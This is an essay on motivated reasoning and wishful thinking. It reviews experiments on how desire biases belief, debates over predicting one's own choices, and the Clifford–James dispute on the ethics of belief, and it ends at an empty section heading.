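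These results are awkward for theories in which the mind weighs the comfort of a false belief against its cost, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Engelmann and colleagues began with a theory of this kind, which predicts a gap W between a person's credence in the right answer for harmless patterns and for bad ones:

$$W=\frac{2\,\sigma_z\,q\,Z}{M+2\lambda}$$

Z is how bad the outcome would be, q is its probability if the bad pattern appears, and σ_z is how much the person minds anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. In the formula, the gap is proportional to Z. But when the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, the gap grew by only about 2.7 points, which could be chance, although people said they felt more anxious. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that people deceive themselves as much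 as the evidence allows, and that doing so is not difficult up to that limit.

Whether people's beliefs changed, and not just their answers, is less certain. In the shock experiment, people also said how confident they were, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. These estimates were about as biased as the answers, so people weren't just pressing the more comforting button. Eye movements are also an unlikely explanation, because 0.15 seconds leaves little time to look elsewhere. But someone who dreads a shock may be reluctant to say it is likely, even for money.

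We can't learn much about hope from the experiments with losses. In the fifth experiment, when the same sums of money appeared as gains, people were slightly pessimistic. They may have been hedging, since correctly reporting "no gain" earned them the accuracy bonus in rounds when they didn't receive the gain. People who said they liked risk were less pessimistic.

Earlier experiments on gains also produced mixed results. In *Belief updating*, the economist Kai Barron found no difference between people's responses to good and bad financial news. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl, who found that wishes affected people's predictions of what would happen but not their stated confidence or probabilities. A prediction is partly a choice about what to say, so this pattern suggests that wishes affect action more than belief.

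Fear also made Engelmann and colleagues' participants see less danger, whereas it makes Hume's coward believe in more. This may be because the participants could do nothing about the shock, while someone who can still run away has more to gain from noticing danger.

### Good news and bad news

In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that people change their beliefs about their risk of misfortunes, such as illness or crime, more after good news than after bad news. Participants estimated their own chance of suffering a misfortune, such as card fraud, learned how common it was among people like them, and then estimated their own chance again. Someone who began at 40% and learned that the average was 30% might drop to 32%, while someone who began at 20% and learned the same average might rise only to 24%.

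Researchers can't randomly assign people's desires about events such as fraud, because hardly anyone wants to be a victim. They have to compare how people respond to good and bad news, and Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this comparison can make perfectly rational people look optimistic.

Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people suffer card fraud, but puts her own risk at 20% because she is careful. She then learns that the average is 30%. If her carefulness changes her odds by the same factor as before, her new odds should be

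$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.2/0.8}{0.4/0.6}\approx 0.16$$

This is a probability of about 14%, so she should lower her estimate. The news is good for her, because fraud is rarer than she thought. But the usual analysis compares the 30% with her 20% estimate of her own risk and classifies the news as bad, so she seems to have become more optimistic after bad news. People often think their own risk is below average, so misclassifications like this can make a whole group look biased in the same direction.

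The response scale can also create a false difference between how people respond to good and bad news. On a scale from 0 to 100%, someone can overestimate a 20% risk by up to 80 points but underestimate it by only 20. Good news, that a risk is lower than expected, can therefore correct bigger errors, and people should revise their estimates more when the error is bigger.

Researchers can check for these problems by asking about events that nobody has strong feelings about, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. If people still change their estimates more in one direction, desire is unlikely to be the reason. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, did this in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They found an apparent bias for neutral events, but the results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they couldn't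 interpret.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people and found no such bias. They used events with probabilities between 10% and 70% and accepted answers between 3% and 77%, which left people equal room to overestimate and underestimate. They attribute Burton and colleagues' result to a different scale and a different mix of probabilities. An earlier version of their reply, *Failure to Replicate Burton, Harris, Shah & Hahn (2021)* (Garrett and Sharot, 2021), combined these experiments with a fourth by the same team, for a total of 500 people, and again found no bias.

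Finding no bias for neutral events removes one objection to the 2011 result, but it doesn't establish that desire caused the original asymmetry. The new experiment was fairly small, Garrett and Sharot hadn't preregistered it, and Sharot was defending her own earlier finding. They also have evidence that people change their estimates of *pleasant* events more when those turn out to be more likely than expected, which a general tendency to lower estimates couldn't produce. But Shah and colleagues had disputed the findings on pleasant events too, and the debate depends heavily on how researchers classify and analyse the answers. The shock experiments are better evidence because the same pattern is bad news in one round and good news in another.

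### Testing a favourite policy

In *Motivated Reasoning in Causally Ambiguous Explore-Exploit Situations*, Caddick and Rottman asked people to try out economic policies in an imaginary country and make its economy grow as much as possible. Participants wrongly concluded that policies that matched their politics worked better. The bias was larger when a policy's short-term and long-term effects differed.

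*Motivated Reasoning in an Explore‐Exploit Task* (2021) gives the example of raising or cutting funding for border security. If a cut increases output by 2 points a round for five rounds, then reduces it by 3 points a round for the next ten, the total effect is a loss of 20 points. But a supporter of the cut can attribute the early gains to it and the later losses to something else. Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for a preferred answer, as it did with Engelmann and colleagues' patches.

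The participants chose which policies to try, so they may also have seen different evidence. As in Kahan's studies, their politics reflected what they expected as well as what they wanted, so Caddick and Rottman can't separate the two. Randomly assigning people to a party that gains from a policy's success would be a better test.

### Avoiding information

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease that a genetic test can predict. A result could help someone decide when to retire or whether to have children, but people were reluctant to take the test, and before testing they were too optimistic about their chances. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the optimism doesn't establish wishful thinking, because nobody varied what these people wanted to believe. The reluctance is fairly good evidence that people sometimes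 avoid useful information, though some may have had practical reasons, such as worries about insurance.

Experiments can control the motive better. *People's motivations bias how they gather information*, from Neuroscience News, describes one in which people gathered evidence about whether they were in a good or a bad situation. They couldn't change which one they were in, and they earned the most by being accurate. They stopped sooner when they reached the pleasant conclusion, and needed a smaller proportion of the evidence to favour it. A second group behaved the same way.

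These people may have weighed the evidence they had fairly, like the house buyer who stops at the third house. Suppose the two situations are equally likely and each piece of evidence points to the true one 60% of the time. A woman stops after one piece if it is favourable, and looks at exactly one more if it isn't.

| Evidence she sees | How often this happens | Her credence that the situation is good |
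|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 50% | 0.60 |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | 24% | 0.50 |
| Unfavourable, then unfavourable | 26% | 0.31 |

About twice as many people like her would end up hopeful as fearful. Their average credence would still be accurate, at 0.5, because the fearful people would be more confident in their conclusion. So most people in a group can be hopeful without anyone having misread the evidence.

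### The sceptical case

Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris, who also worked on the study of neutral events, doubt that experiments on motivated reasoning show as much as people think. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014), they point out that psychologists use the word "bias" for very different things, including how people choose evidence and how they evaluate it. People have to choose evidence, and we can't call their selection bad without a standard for a good one.

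Many supposed signs of motivated reasoning also appear when people have no reason to prefer one answer over another. In experiments from the 1960s, people drew coloured chips from a bag that was either 60% red and 40% blue or the reverse. After six red chips and two blue ones, someone who began undecided should be about 84% sure that the bag is mostly red. People typically adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by too little. When they had to pay for each chip, they often bought too few before deciding. So a voter who barely responds to criticism of her party, or makes up her mind after one article, may be treating political evidence the way she would treat the chips.

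This objection is strong against experiments that only show people resisting unwelcome evidence, but weaker against Leong's and Engelmann's. A general reluctance to change one's mind can't explain why people interpret the same kind of picture differently after a bet or a threat that provides no information about the picture.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists three questions that researchers haven't answered: what sets off motivated reasoning, which mental processes produce the bias, and how to tell whether a particular bias comes from motivation.

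Kunda thought that any wish about a conclusion could be enough to trigger motivated reasoning, while others think the conclusion has to matter to how people see themselves. A coffee drinker who dismisses a study about the risks of coffee may want to keep enjoying her coffee, or she may think of herself as a coffee drinker and feel criticised. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that identity isn't necessary, since it is hard to see how anybody's identity could depend on which way stripes lean. Hutmacher and colleagues mention similar evidence from simple reward-learning tasks. But they also note that researchers don't know whether the same mechanism operates in these tasks and in complex social questions, so we can't assume that the findings about stripes apply to politics.

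### How strong the evidence is for each entry point

The strongest evidence is for motivation's effect on action. People change their answers when the payments change, even when nothing in their eye movements suggests that they see anything differently. Both sides in the dispute over whether motivation affects perception accept this.

Desire seems to affect how people gather evidence. They look towards what is valuable, stop searching sooner when they like the answer, and put off tests that might bring bad news. Each finding has weaknesses, but the findings come from different methods and support the same conclusion.

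The evidence on how people represent the world is good but narrower. The maze experiments showed that people represent the obstacles that matter to their goals, but did not show that people leave out obstacles because they dislike them.

The evidence that motivation affects credence is the weakest overall, although Engelmann and colleagues' experiments are the largest and among the best controlled in this section. They make it likely that a threat can bias how people judge ambiguous evidence, by a few percentage points in some tasks and more in others. It is much less clear that the hope of a gain does the same, or that desire biases the political and personal beliefs people usually mean when they accuse each other of wishful thinking.

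## Predictions about one's own actions

In the experiments with shocks and losses, participants' beliefs could not change which way the stripes leaned, but people do have some control over their own future actions. A woman who wonders whether she will go to the gym tomorrow can estimate the answer from her past record, but she can also settle it by deciding to go. Her desires ought to influence that decision, so they will almost inevitably affect her beliefs about what she will do.

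Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, use the example of a marathon that assigns places by lottery. Suppose a runner has an 80% chance of getting a place. If she gets one and nothing outside her control interferes, the chance that she runs is also 80%, because marathons are hard and people give up. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner can't treat them alike. She can make her decision to run conditional on getting a place, but not on running. If she uses the second figure to predict what she will do, she ends up thinking "I will run, though there's a 20% chance that I won't", which sounds incoherent.

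### The climber's leap

*Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher and psychologist William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape from a dangerous position only by a terrible leap. The climber has never tried such a leap and has no evidence that he can do it. He jumps firmly and gets across if he is confident, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls.

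Suppose the leap succeeds with probability 0.9 if his credence in success is at least 0.5, and with probability 0.2 otherwise.

| His credence in success | Chance of success if he holds it | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Accurate |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Too hopeful |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Too gloomy |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Accurate |
| 1 | 0.9 | Too hopeful |

If f(c) is the chance of success when his credence is c, then his credence is accurate when

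$$c = f(c)$$

For the walker with the umbrella, f is flat. The chance of rain is 0.4 whatever the walker believes, so 0.4 is the only accurate credence. The climber has two accurate credences, 0.2 and 0.9, and following the evidence won't settle which he should adopt. If he starts at 0.6 and notices that people as confident as he is usually succeed, he will move up to 0.9. If he starts at 0.4, similar reflection will take him down to 0.2. But he wants to live, which gives him a reason to adopt 0.9, and he can do so without being wrong about anything.

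Some measures of accuracy do separate the two credences. The average squared error, which compares the climber's credence with the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), is 0.09 at a credence of 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.2. Confidence is more accurate by this measure, but only because a 90% chance of success leaves less uncertainty about the outcome than a 20% chance. If timid climbers survived just 5% of the time, a credence of 0.05 would have an average squared error of about 0.048 and would be more accurate than 0.9.

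A strict two-stage mind can do badly here without making a mistake at either stage. Suppose the climber could also wait for rescuers, who would have a 50% chance of saving him. If he first estimates that he has a 20% chance of making the leap, he should wait. His estimate is accurate and waiting is the best choice given that estimate, but he would have had a 90% chance of surviving if he had been confident and jumped.

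### Deciding and predicting

The climber can't make the leap succeed just by deciding that it will, but people can decide many other things about their future. Anscombe distinguished between saying "I am going to" to express an intention and saying it to express an estimate. The speaker's reasons for an intention are about what it would be good to make happen, while reasons for an estimate are about what is likely.

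Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes a father playing chess with his daughter. The father might predict that he will lose because she is the better player, or decide to lose because she has had a bad day. Either way, he expects to lose. Hieronymi thinks the father's reasons distinguish the two cases better than the usual talk of first-person and third-person points of view.

The runner's decision to run the marathon can be conditional on having a healthy ankle, but not on still wanting to run when the day comes. Marušić and Schwenkler explain that an injured ankle would be a reason not to run, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not. Evidence that she may give up is still a reason to join a training group, and perhaps to watch *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, similarly recommends that a smoker who knows how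 hard it is to quit should find support and avoid starting his attempt at a stressful time. If he treated his odds of quitting like lottery odds, he would ignore that quitting is up to him.

Marušić and Schwenkler accept that the 20% chance of failure can prevent the runner from knowing that she will run. They think she can still reasonably believe it, because beliefs about one's own actions don't have to meet the usual standards of evidence. But suppose she has her place in the race and is deciding whether to pay for a non-refundable hotel room. She then needs to consider the 80% chance that she will run, however firmly she intends to.

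### Intentions as beliefs

The philosopher David Velleman argues that an intention is a belief. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* describes this belief as a self-fulfilling expectation that comes from a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as such. The desire is essential to the definition. An insomniac may lie awake because he expects to, but he doesn't intend to, because he doesn't want to.

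A woman wondering whether she will have soup or a sandwich for lunch can expect either and be right, because she will have whichever she expects. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes her as able to correctly affirm either of two incompatible claims. Like the climber, she has more than one accurate belief available, and her desires can determine which one she adopts.

Before a woman chooses between soup and another lunch, her evidence about which she will have may not favour either. She has good grounds for expecting to have soup only once she has formed that expectation. Langton, in *Intention as Faith* (2010), compares this to the faith of William James's climber, and critics of Velleman object that it makes every intention an unjustified leap. Velleman replies by distinguishing accepting a claim in order to reflect the truth from accepting it in order to create the truth. The woman accepts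 that she will have soup in the second way, and this leads her to have it, so she isn't guessing as a forecaster would be if he predicted rain without evidence.

Michael Bratman's examples are harder for Velleman to explain. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that, once he is on his bicycle, he might ride past it out of habit. He seems to intend to stop without expecting that he will.

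### Betting on one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that people deciding between options shouldn't assign probabilities to which one they will choose. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) starts from bets. Suppose the woman choosing lunch values soup £1 more than a sandwich, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she has soup. She can buy the ticket and then order soup, so the ticket is worth up to £10 to her. If the price she would pay measures her credence, she is certain that she will have soup. But then the sandwich is no longer a real possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide.

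A ticket that pays £10 if she has the sandwich is worth up to £9 to her, because she would have to give up the soup to collect. If someone offers her the tickets one at a time, her betting rates are 1 for soup and 0.9 for the sandwich. These add up to 1.9, so they can't be probabilities.

James Joyce, who defends credences about one's own actions, blames the way Levi measures belief. This seems a better diagnosis than concluding that she has no credences about her lunch, because bets are a good guide to credence only when the bettor can't influence the result. That is why Savage's method used states of the world that the agent can't change.

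Levi calls credences about one's own actions a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he doesn't say that having them is incoherent. In the expected utility formula, the value of having soup depends on what would happen if an agent had it, and the probability that she will have it doesn't appear.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, rejects both the betting argument and the claim that these credences are useless. Someone who doubts that she will follow through might well be wary of betting on herself. Levi answers that the action then isn't one of her options, because an option is something she will certainly carry out if she chooses it. This answer saves the argument but greatly narrows its scope. The runner can choose to sign up today, but running in six months is not an option for her in Levi's sense, and neither are most of the resolutions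 that people worry about keeping.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that people can have credences about their own choices while deliberating. If a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq has no credence that he will go to Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he does, he can't have a credence that she will worry either. His credences would also vanish when he started deliberating and return when he finished, without any new evidence. He usually knows more about his own inclinations than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could estimate what he will do and he couldn't.

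Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps in people's predictions about their own actions are harmless. Suppose the detective Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now walking round the garden thinking about new evidence. Saying she is still 75% confident would be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new figure yet. People deciding what to do are in a similar position.

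They also offer a deeper reason, which is that someone who is asked to predict a choice he is now facing can only answer by making it. When a guest-house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, the guest thinks about the toast, not his psychology. If she then asks whether he *expects* to have toast this morning, he can only answer by deciding whether to have it. She could sensibly ask what he expects to order tomorrow, because he isn't deciding that yet.

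Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about what to call a credence. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is a bad argument, but holds that people need beliefs about their decisions to explain how those decisions lead to action. On this reading, neither side thinks the guest's probability of ordering toast bears on whether he *should* order it.

A prediction about one choice can be a good reason for making another. For example, a man who expects to drink too much on a night out has a reason to take less cash. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends this use of self-prediction against the worry that it amounts to denying one's own agency. The man can take precautions against his drinking and still be responsible for it.

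### Backing a project

Ordinary speech also mixes prediction with commitment. In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon (2024) recalls asking volunteers at a workshop to write down something they believed. She planned to discuss what the world would look like if each belief were true or false, but the volunteers wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". At first she thought they didn't know what beliefs were for, but she later decided that they were using a different and equally useful concept.

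Salamon compares ordinary beliefs to bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect. *Believing in* something is more like backing a crowdfunding campaign, where the project goes ahead only if enough people pay for it. Someone who believes in a bakery is investing in it, or thinks investing in it would bring good returns. It makes sense to believe in good things rather than bad ones, but not to predict snow because snow would be good. People can also believe in a bakery more or less *strongly*, and its founder may be deeply committed yet not very surprised if it fails.

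In Salamon's main example, someone is writing a difficult email and aims to finish in three hours, although interruptions and new confusions will make it take ten on average. The target helps with many small decisions, such as how long to spend looking for a word. If the email has twelve paragraphs, three hours allows 15 minutes for each. Planning for ten hours would allow 50, and the writer might spend them polishing sentences that don't matter. But if a colleague asks when the email will arrive, the writer should give the ten-hour figure.

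The target combines a plan to work as if the email will take three hours with a prediction that working this way will go well, rather than being a third kind of state alongside beliefs and desires. Salamon says much the same, adding that believing in something is a choice as well as a prediction. Not all her readers recognised the concept. One uses "I believe in you" to mean roughly that a bet on the other person's success would be a good one.

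Backing matters most when several people have to cooperate. A commenter in a related discussion gives the example of four friends starting a band. The band has a 70% chance of success if everyone stays and none if anyone leaves, and each friend will stay only if the chance is at least 50%. If each thinks the other three are 95% likely to stay, each estimates the chance of success at 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 60%, so they all stay. If each thinks the others are 80% likely to stay, the estimate falls to about 36%, and they all leave. As with the climber, both hope and doubt tend to be self-fulfilling.

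A member might therefore announce that the band is certain to succeed. Salamon's test for whether this is deception is a good one. It asks whether the statement would still work if listeners could see how the speaker arrived at it. "I'm in for a year if you are" would pass, but a claim of certainty from someone who privately thinks the chance is 70% would not.

Salamon reports that she learned to separate commitment from prediction partly by playing difficult games for about 20 hours, practising playing to win while expecting to lose. If other people can learn this, James's climber may need less faith than James thought. Perhaps his nerves depend on whether he is fully committed to the leap, not on what he predicts. He could then commit first and afterwards predict, correctly, that a committed climber has a 90% chance. Salamon's evidence is her own experience and that of a few acquaintances,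 so it is unclear how many people could do this before a dangerous leap.

### Planning in pieces

In December 2025, Salamon and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how separate planning and prediction are. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Yudkowsky describes getting out of bed by putting an image of himself getting up into his pending motor plan and letting it happen. This sounds like active inference, in which the brain moves the body by predicting movement, and a reader asked whether that theory had inspired the technique. Yudkowsky said the technique was older. Another reader hoped he didn't believe that people merely predict their actions and then watch them happen.

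In his reply, he wrote that prediction and planning "remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He thinks human brains are badly designed and have reused bits of predictive machinery to send control signals, much as the body uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product of metabolism, as a signal. He compared theorists who combine prediction and planning in one equation to a town that adds up its elevation, population and founding year on its sign.

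The joke is a little unfair to expected free energy, since agents that use it keep their predictions and preferences in separate matrices. But that separation supports his main point. Two functions can share parts and still be different, so finding the same neurons active in both wanting and predicting wouldn't show that wanting is a kind of predicting.

Salamon partly disagrees. She accepts his view for a single agent with perhaps three hypotheses and a few possible actions, but not for someone writing a blog post, who can't consider every possible string of characters. The writer has to decide about parts, such as which readers to aim at and whether to include a certain idea. To judge whether the post should be for readers like Alice or readers like Bob, the writer has to *predict* whether it will contain the idea, but later has to *decide* whether to include it. Salamon finds that her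 own thinking constantly switches between predicting and deciding, and considers it plausible that other kinds of intelligence could develop in the same way.

For example, the post might have these values:

| | Includes the idea | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| For readers like Alice | 10 | 2 |
| For readers like Bob | 3 | 6 |

If the writer thinks there is a 30% chance that she will include the idea, writing for Alice is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and writing for Bob is worth 5.1. She chooses Bob, and then leaves the idea out because Bob wouldn't like it. If she instead thinks the chance is 60%, Alice is worth 6.8 and Bob 4.2, so she chooses Alice and includes the idea. Each prediction leads her to a plan that she can't improve by changing only one part, but the first plan is worth 6 and the second 10.

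She could avoid the worse plan by comparing all four combinations, but with 30 yes-or-no choices there would be more than a billion. Another commenter added that a more intelligent agent has a more complicated mind to predict, so greater intelligence may not solve the problem.

Salamon's example shows that a planner may need predictions about its own unfinished plans, and that those predictions depend on what it wants. It doesn't show that deciding and predicting are the same. At each moment, the writer treats the 30% either as a fact to plan around or as something she can change. Leaving out the idea *because* she had given it only a 30% chance would be the mistake that Levi and Joyce both warn about. So Yudkowsky can be right that there are two kinds of work, while Salamon is right that an agent with a large plan can't finish one before starting the other.

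Salamon also suspects that "believing in" atoms may be partly an investment in building and maintaining a set of concepts that includes them. If so, motivation affects which concepts people use to represent the world. But a chemist who chooses concepts for their usefulness can still rely on experiments to find out how much a sample weighs.

### What remains of distinctness and independence

Velleman's theory is the most serious threat to the distinctness claim here, because it makes a single state both a belief and a plan. But it reduces intentions, not desires, to beliefs, and it needs a separate desire to explain why the insomniac doesn't intend to lie awake. Like Millikan's account, it suggests that intentions can have both directions of fit. Philip Clark disputes even this in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, where he argues that someone who intends to do something must believe that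 she will do it, but that the intention is not even partly the belief.

The climber's case depends on belief and desire being distinct. He wants to live just as much when his credence is 0.2 as when it is 0.9, so his desire can stay the same while his belief changes.

Independence is harder to defend, because the woman choosing lunch, like the agents in the dark room, has expectations that depend on what she wants. If she learns that the soup contains mushrooms, which she hates, she correctly stops expecting to have it. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, groups Velleman with Joyce because both identify decisions with beliefs that the agent's evidence doesn't settle in advance. If either is right, choosing normally involves forming some beliefs under the influence of desire.

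But this exception covers only matters that depend on what the agent does or believes. It doesn't apply to a patient whose medical test is already finished, or to a football fan watching at home. In those cases f is flat, and only one credence is accurate.

Even when confidence affects the outcome, the effect may be too small to create a second accurate credence. Suppose confidence raised the climber's chance of success only from 0.2 to 0.3. Any credence of 0.5 or more would then be too high, and only 0.2 would be accurate. Being confident would still improve his chances, but he would have to overestimate them by at least 0.2.

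## Whether motivation should be kept out of belief

A climber who can improve his chances only by overestimating them has a reason to break the confinement claim and let his desires influence his beliefs. Experiments can show that people let their wishes influence their beliefs, but they can't show whether people should. The confinement claim needs an argument, and the usual one goes roughly like this:

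1. A belief serves many plans, including some that its owner hasn't made yet.
2. If a person bends a belief to suit one plan, it will mislead them in others.
3. Whatever caution or hope a plan calls for, they can apply it when they act.
4. So bending the belief does harm, and gains nothing they couldn't have had anyway.

Suppose a man hears a rustle in his woodpile, and on his evidence there is a 2% chance that it is a snake. If stepping away is a loss of 1 and staying next to a real snake is a loss of 100, he should step away whenever he thinks the chance of a snake is above 1%. So he steps away, though he still thinks there is probably no snake.

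That evening he considers paying a snake catcher 10 to clear the woodpile, which would save him another loss of 100 if there is a snake. If he had raised his credence to 0.5 that morning to be safe, he would now pay when he shouldn't.

| Decision | With a credence of 0.02 | With a credence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to step away | Steps away and loses 1 | Steps away and loses 1 |
| Whether to hire the snake catcher | Doesn't, and loses 2 on average | Does, and loses 10 |

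The inflated credence gained him nothing in the morning and lost him 8 in the evening. But the example assumes that he uses the same belief for more than one decision, that he can adjust his caution when he acts, and that the belief has no value in itself. Critics of the confinement claim have challenged all three assumptions.

### Clifford's shipowner

The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford thought every belief, however trivial, affects other beliefs and actions. His *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it isn't seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself how many storms it has survived, trusts in Providence and stops suspecting the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers'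 deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

Clifford blames the shipowner for believing without good evidence that his ship was sound, as well as for sending her out without an inspection. He accepts that a man certain of his ship would still have a duty to have her examined, but argues that the belief matters too, because people who hold a belief, or even want to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as people who are in doubt. He adds that each belief joins a body of beliefs that guides all of a person's actions, and that "no part of it can be isolated from the rest". In his view, careless believers also encourage other people to lie to them. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

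Clifford is right about the inspection. Suppose an overhaul costs 5 and losing the ship would cost 100. At a 10% risk of sinking, the overhaul saves 10 on average and is worth paying for. Once the shipowner persuades himself that the risk is only 1%, the overhaul seems to save only 1, so he can skip it with a clear conscience even if he cares about the passengers.

Clifford's claim that no belief is harmless is much less clearly true. Many people are superstitious about football but careful about medicine, and he gives no evidence that their superstition makes them less careful.

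Clifford says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, partly because acting can produce the missing evidence. This is close to the third premise of the confinement argument.

### James's right to believe

William James thought Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. *The Will to Believe* defends a right to believe without sufficient evidence when a person faces a *genuine option*, which is a very important and unavoidable choice between hypotheses the person could take seriously. In James's example, choosing whether to go out with or without an umbrella is avoidable, because a person can stay at home. When the evidence can't settle a genuine option, James argues, our feelings have to settle it, because leaving the question open is also a choice and carries the same risk of missing the truth.

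In James's view, we have two duties that can conflict: to believe truths and to avoid errors. We can put a number on the conflict. Suppose believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood costs k, and suspending judgment is worth 0. If p is a person's credence, believing is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, so the person should believe when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

Somebody who thinks an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good should believe a claim only if its probability is above 0.9, while somebody who weighs them equally should believe it if its probability is above 0.5. James compares Clifford to a general who would keep his soldiers out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. Evidence about the world can't determine how to weigh error against truth, so James is right that something else has to. But this weighting only determines when a person should treat a question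 as closed, and doesn't change how probable the claim is.

This makes some of James's cases less troubling for the confinement claim. He compares a religious sceptic to a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he isn't sure she will prove an angel. The man has to choose, but he can propose while thinking there is a 60% chance they will be happy. James measures belief by willingness to act, so he might say that a man who proposes at 60% already believes. In that case James is defending bold action, which the confinement claim allows.

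Other cases are harder to explain away. Some beliefs are self-fulfilling, like the climber's. The evidence for others comes only to people who have already shown some trust. A man who demands proof of everything his companions tell him won't make friends, so he won't find out whether they would have liked him. He could perhaps act trustingly without believing anything new, but people are often good at noticing when somebody is only pretending.

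James's argument may be best suited to questions where the evidence doesn't favour any particular credence. If two reasonable people have credences of 0.1 and 0.5 that the universe has a purpose, and no evidence they could get would bring them to agree, a hopeful person might ask why hope shouldn't decide between the two figures. A defender of confinement can reply that hope has no connection with whether the universe has a purpose, but then needs to explain what should determine the prior instead.

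### Whether usefulness can justify a belief

Modern philosophers have continued the dispute by asking whether the benefits of a belief can make it rational. *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (Kelly, 2002) argues that they can't, although the benefits can lead a person to acquire the belief. A nervous parent who wants to believe that her child has arrived safely can call to check. A man who would win money by believing that the lights are on in his office can go and switch them on. Both end up with the belief they wanted and excellent evidence for it.

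Kelly tests what a belief rests on by asking what would make the person give it up. Suppose an agnostic accepts Pascal's argument that believing in God is the best bet, and spends years attending services among believers until she believes. Then a despot takes power and starts persecuting believers. She sees that believing is now a bad bet, but she still believes. If the despot had taken power while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped attending services. So the expected benefit of believing was her reason for going to services, but it was not what her belief rested on. The experimenters who spoiled the rats' food used the same kind of test.

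Kelly concludes that beliefs by their nature cannot rest on usefulness, and that usefulness therefore can't make them rational. The agnostic is a convincing example, but other people might respond differently. In Rigoli's model, Sally changes her mind about climate change as soon as her friends' ridicule no longer matters. If people like Sally exist, some beliefs do rest on usefulness, and Kelly would need another reason to call them irrational.

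In a 2003 paper, Kelly also argued against reducing reasons for belief to practical reasons. Suppose a woman doesn't want to know how a film ends, and a stranger blurts out that the hero dies. She now has a reason to believe it, even though believing it serves none of her goals and spoils one.

*No Exception for Belief* (Rinard, 2017) argues that we should judge beliefs the same way we judge everything else. Rinard imagines a birthday present with three buttons. The first transports the owner to a rainforest in Costa Rica, the second plays a favourite album, and the third produces a belief in an afterlife, against the owner's evidence. All three would make the owner happier. If that makes it rational to be in the rainforest and to listen to the album, Rinard sees no good reason to treat the belief differently.

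On this view, people should still follow the evidence most of the time, because true beliefs usually serve them best. For example, someone who wants to attend a lecture needs to know when and where it is. Rinard compares a person who always follows the evidence to a singer who always sings in tune. Singing in tune is nearly always sensible, but not when a tyrant threatens to torture the singer for it.

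One compromise is to say that the belief in an afterlife is practically rational but evidentially irrational. Rinard objects that rationality should be able to guide people, and nobody can satisfy both standards, since that would require both believing something and not believing it. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because tact and honesty also sometimes conflict, and we don't conclude that there is only one standard for what to say.

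Kelly and Rinard can agree that pressing the third button might be sensible, and this case is the harder problem for the confinement claim. The comfort comes from believing in the afterlife, so the owner can't get it by being more hopeful when acting. But the belief will also affect other plans. Someone who is certain of an afterlife might take more risks on a mountain, or put off making peace with a dying father.

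People may also be bad at judging this trade-off. Hennicke (2026) proposes that wishful thinkers see the benefits of a belief accurately but underestimate its costs, and keep doing so because they avoid anything that might make them doubt. This is a theory rather than an experimental result. If it is right, a person who has pressed the button would have trouble finding out whether it was a mistake.

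Sometimes a person can get the benefit of believing something by *supposing* it instead. Kelly thinks consequences can make it rational to suppose something, as when a planner supposes that an unlikely disaster will happen in order to work out how to prepare for it. The planner still considers the disaster unlikely. Supposing is less likely to help Rinard's seriously ill patient, who knows she has a better chance of surviving if she believes she will recover.

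### Snakes and sticks

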